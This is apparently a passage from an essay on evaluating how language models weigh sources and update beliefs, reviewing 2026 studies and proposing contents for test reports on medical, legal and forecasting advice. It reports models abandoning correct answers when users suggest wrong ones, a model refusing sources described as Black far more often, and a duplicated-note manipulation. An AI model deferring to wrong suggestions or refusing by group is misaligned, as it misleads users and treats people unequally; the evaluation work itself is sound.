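Users rarely supply an audit of their sources, so if a doctor pastes in a news article, the model has to judge for itself how reliable the newspaper is. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested how well 13 models do this, including GPT-5, the newest. Each model first answered a numerical question, such as what Angola's teacher-to-pupil ratio was in 1984. The researchers then claimed that one of 132 news sites had given a particular figure, and asked the model for its answer again. The claimed figure was the true one multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3.

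The sites varied in popularity and reliability, with reliability measured by a composite of existing ratings. When two sites of different reliability made the same claim, the models moved further for the more reliable one 51 to 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. The size of the movement correlated at 0.07 with popularity and 0.03 with reliability. Both correlations are tiny, so the main finding is that the models hardly took the source into account, although Ashkinaze and colleagues emphasize that popularity mattered twice as much as reliability. Larger and newer models were no better at this.

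The problem arose partly because the models misjudged the sites and partly because they didn't use their own judgments. When prompted to rate reliability first, the models gave ratings that correlated at 0.41 with the published ones. Their updates then correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings, but only 0.09 with the published ones. Asking for a rating first helped a little. Telling the models to combine the evidence in a Bayesian way also made the source matter more, but it led them to abandon more correct answers.

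The experiment can't show how large the updates should have been, because a site's rating isn't an error rate. The claims were equally likely to be false whichever site they came from, so ignoring the site didn't make the models less accurate in the experiment. A reader might also suspect that the user had misquoted a respected newspaper, but the results were similar when Ashkinaze and colleagues told two models that a web search had verified the attribution.

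A source can also be reliable on one subject and not another. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) tests this using fictional informants with known accuracy records, who give either a natural or a spiritual explanation of the same event. In an equivalent clinic item, the clerk would report on an X-ray after an audit that covered only blood tests.

Without a source's record, a model may rely on how the source presents itself. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed six models a workplace conversation in which four sources disagreed about a figure. Some versions supported one source's figure with impossible statistics, such as a 95% confidence interval 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400. The interval should have been more than 50 times as wide. All six models nearly always spotted this flaw when they reviewed the claim by itself. In the conversation,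 however, Claude Opus 4.5 moved 67% of the way from the other sources' average to the source's figure when the statistics were impossible, and 68% of the way when they were valid.

Telling the models to check the statistics made them trust valid statistics less as well as impossible ones, which Pradhan and Goley describe as blanket scepticism. That description fits Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose movement fell by 15 percentage points for impossible statistics and 17 for valid ones. It fits Opus less well, because its movement fell by 24 points for impossible statistics and only 5 for valid ones.

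### Judging a source by what it says

A model can also compare a claim with its prior beliefs. In the experiment with news sites, models did this best on subjects where their first answers were accurate. The method therefore works worst on subjects where those answers are inaccurate, which is where users most need outside information.

Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Wavering Oracles*, measured something similar in ten models, with scientific work in mind. On 600 multiple-choice questions, they suggested a wrong answer when the model had been right and the right answer when it had been wrong. GPT-4o gave up 8% of its right answers and accepted 80% of the corrections. GPT-4o mini gave up fewer right answers (4%) but also accepted fewer corrections (32%). SmolLM3-3B followed every suggestion. Gemini 2.5 Flash was initially the most accurate, at 95%, but accepted only 59% of the corrections.

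A model can score well on this test without judging the suggestion at all. Suppose a model is 95% sure of its answer when it is right and 50% sure when it is wrong, and treats every user as right 80% of the time. With four options and evenly spread errors, a model following Bayes' rule would keep all its right answers and accept every suggestion when its own answer is wrong. It would get a perfect score because its confidence is lower when it is wrong, which is useful but different from recognizing good advice.

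Nee and colleagues also found that the errors of seven models had an average correlation of 0.285, which makes the seven equivalent to about 2.6 independent models. A doctor who gets the same answer from several models should therefore not count each answer as independent confirmation.

Judging sources by their claims can go wrong over a long series of reports. Suppose a source is equally likely to be truthful or to answer by flipping a coin, and it says "positive". A reader who was 90% sure of a positive result raises their trust in the source from 50% to 64%, while one who was 10% sure lowers it to 17%. Each response is reasonable, but the two readers will weigh the source's next report very differently.

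*Knowledge through social networks* simulated groups of agents who adjust their trust in this way and compared them with agents whose trust never changes. Both kinds received evidence about a single claim, and some also heard from their neighbours. Average accuracy was about the same, but groups whose agents adjusted their trust were more likely to split between near certainty that the claim was true and near certainty that it was false. An agent with misleading early evidence could come to distrust the sources that would have corrected it. Communication made such splits more common whether or not agents adjusted their trust, especially in larger networks, partly because agents counted repeated opinions as new evidence.

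These agents follow formulas and aren't language models, so the simulations don't show how often models make this mistake. A tester could find out by starting a long series of reports with several false ones and checking whether the model recovers.

### How much coherence matters

An incoherent model's advice depends on how the user asks. In the worked audit, the model's direct answer for the probability of disease was 0.52, but its credence in the test result implied 0.43. With a treatment threshold of 0.45, a doctor who asked about the disease would treat the patient, while one who asked about the test result and calculated the probability of disease from the answer would not.

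Incoherence also makes a model easier to manipulate. A patient who wants the drug could submit the clerk's note twice. If the model counts the copy as new evidence, its answer rises from 0.303 to 0.398, and the doctor prescribes the drug. A tester can find such weaknesses without waiting for a diagnosis.

In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig argue that coherence deserves less weight than psychologists have given it. They see little evidence that incoherence does people much harm, or that people would fail to learn to avoid it if it did. They add that some rules that work well in practice lead to incoherence. For *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*, Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) surveyed economists about the PSA test for prostate cancer. Those with consistent beliefs about the test's accuracy were, if anything, less accurate about the risk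 of the cancer. Berg and colleagues conclude that consistency may be relatively unimportant in high-stakes decisions that reward accuracy.

The same survey gives a reason to hold advisers to a higher standard. Men's decisions about PSA testing depended more on advice from doctors and family than on their own beliefs about cancer risk. If those beliefs had little effect on what the men did, inconsistencies in them could hardly have done much harm. An adviser's numbers are more likely to affect the decision. Andrews and Sarkar's stock forecasts and Potash's stories also provide some direct evidence that coherence is associated with accuracy in language models.

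The critics are right that coherence isn't enough, but the clinic items also require the correct answer. The story gives the error rates, and 0.303 is the only answer that fits them. A good coherence score on everyday items with no answer key deserves much less weight.

People are incoherent too, so it would be unreasonable to reject a model for small errors that a doctor would also make. The useful comparison is between the doctor's decisions with and without the model. However, thousands of doctors may use the same model. The doctors' own mistakes partly cancel out, but a mistake by the model would push all of them in the same direction.

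### What a test report should contain

Before anyone relies on a model for medical, legal or forecasting advice, a test report should include:

- the exact system tested, including the model version, reasoning setting, prompt, tools and the wording that users will see.
- the decisions it will inform, their thresholds, and how often its errors led to the wrong choice. Even if there are no wrong choices in 300 independent items, the true rate could be as high as 1%.
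- reading and propagation errors, with the slope and intercept across reliabilities, including sources at and below chance.
- results for copied reports, reversed orders, and evidence that a later message discredits.
- results when the same report comes from the user, a third party and a named institution, with the same stated record.
- a separate score for sources with no stated record, since success with stated error rates may not carry over.
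- calibration and accuracy on real cases from the setting where people will use the model.
- decisions by users with the model, without it, and with a simple calculator.
- the registered plan, the number of items, and error bars that account for shared templates.

The report should also count refusals. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, a model refused to consider a source described as Black 46% of the time, compared with 9% for one described as white. When it did not refuse, it assigned an average reliability of 0.85 to the Black source and 0.81 to the white one. Leaving out the refusals would suggest that the model slightly favoured the Black source. Counting each refusal as a reliability of 0.5 lowers the averages to 0.69 for the Black source and 0.78 for the white one.

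If users write in several languages, the tester should translate the same items into each. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) audited four models in English and four Indian languages, but treated its language results as only descriptive because the questions weren't matched across languages.

How much a tester should rely on accuracy or coherence depends on the field. Forecasters eventually learn what happened, so the tester can judge a model mostly by its accuracy and use tests of updating mainly to explain bad forecasts. In medicine, the tester can check many answers against later diagnoses, but needs base rates from the same kind of clinic. A court may never learn the truth, and a witness to a single event usually has no track record. The tester therefore has to rely more on coherence when judging legal advice, although it is weaker evidence than accuracy that the advice is good.

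A model that passes can still give bad advice if the prompt contains the wrong numbers. Suppose the doctor pastes in the usual base rate of 20%, but 30% of the patients at this clinic have the disease. After the clerk reports "positive", the model correctly calculates a probability of 0.303 from the figures it has, and the doctor doesn't treat. With the right base rate, the probability would have been 0.427, and the patient should have had the treatment.
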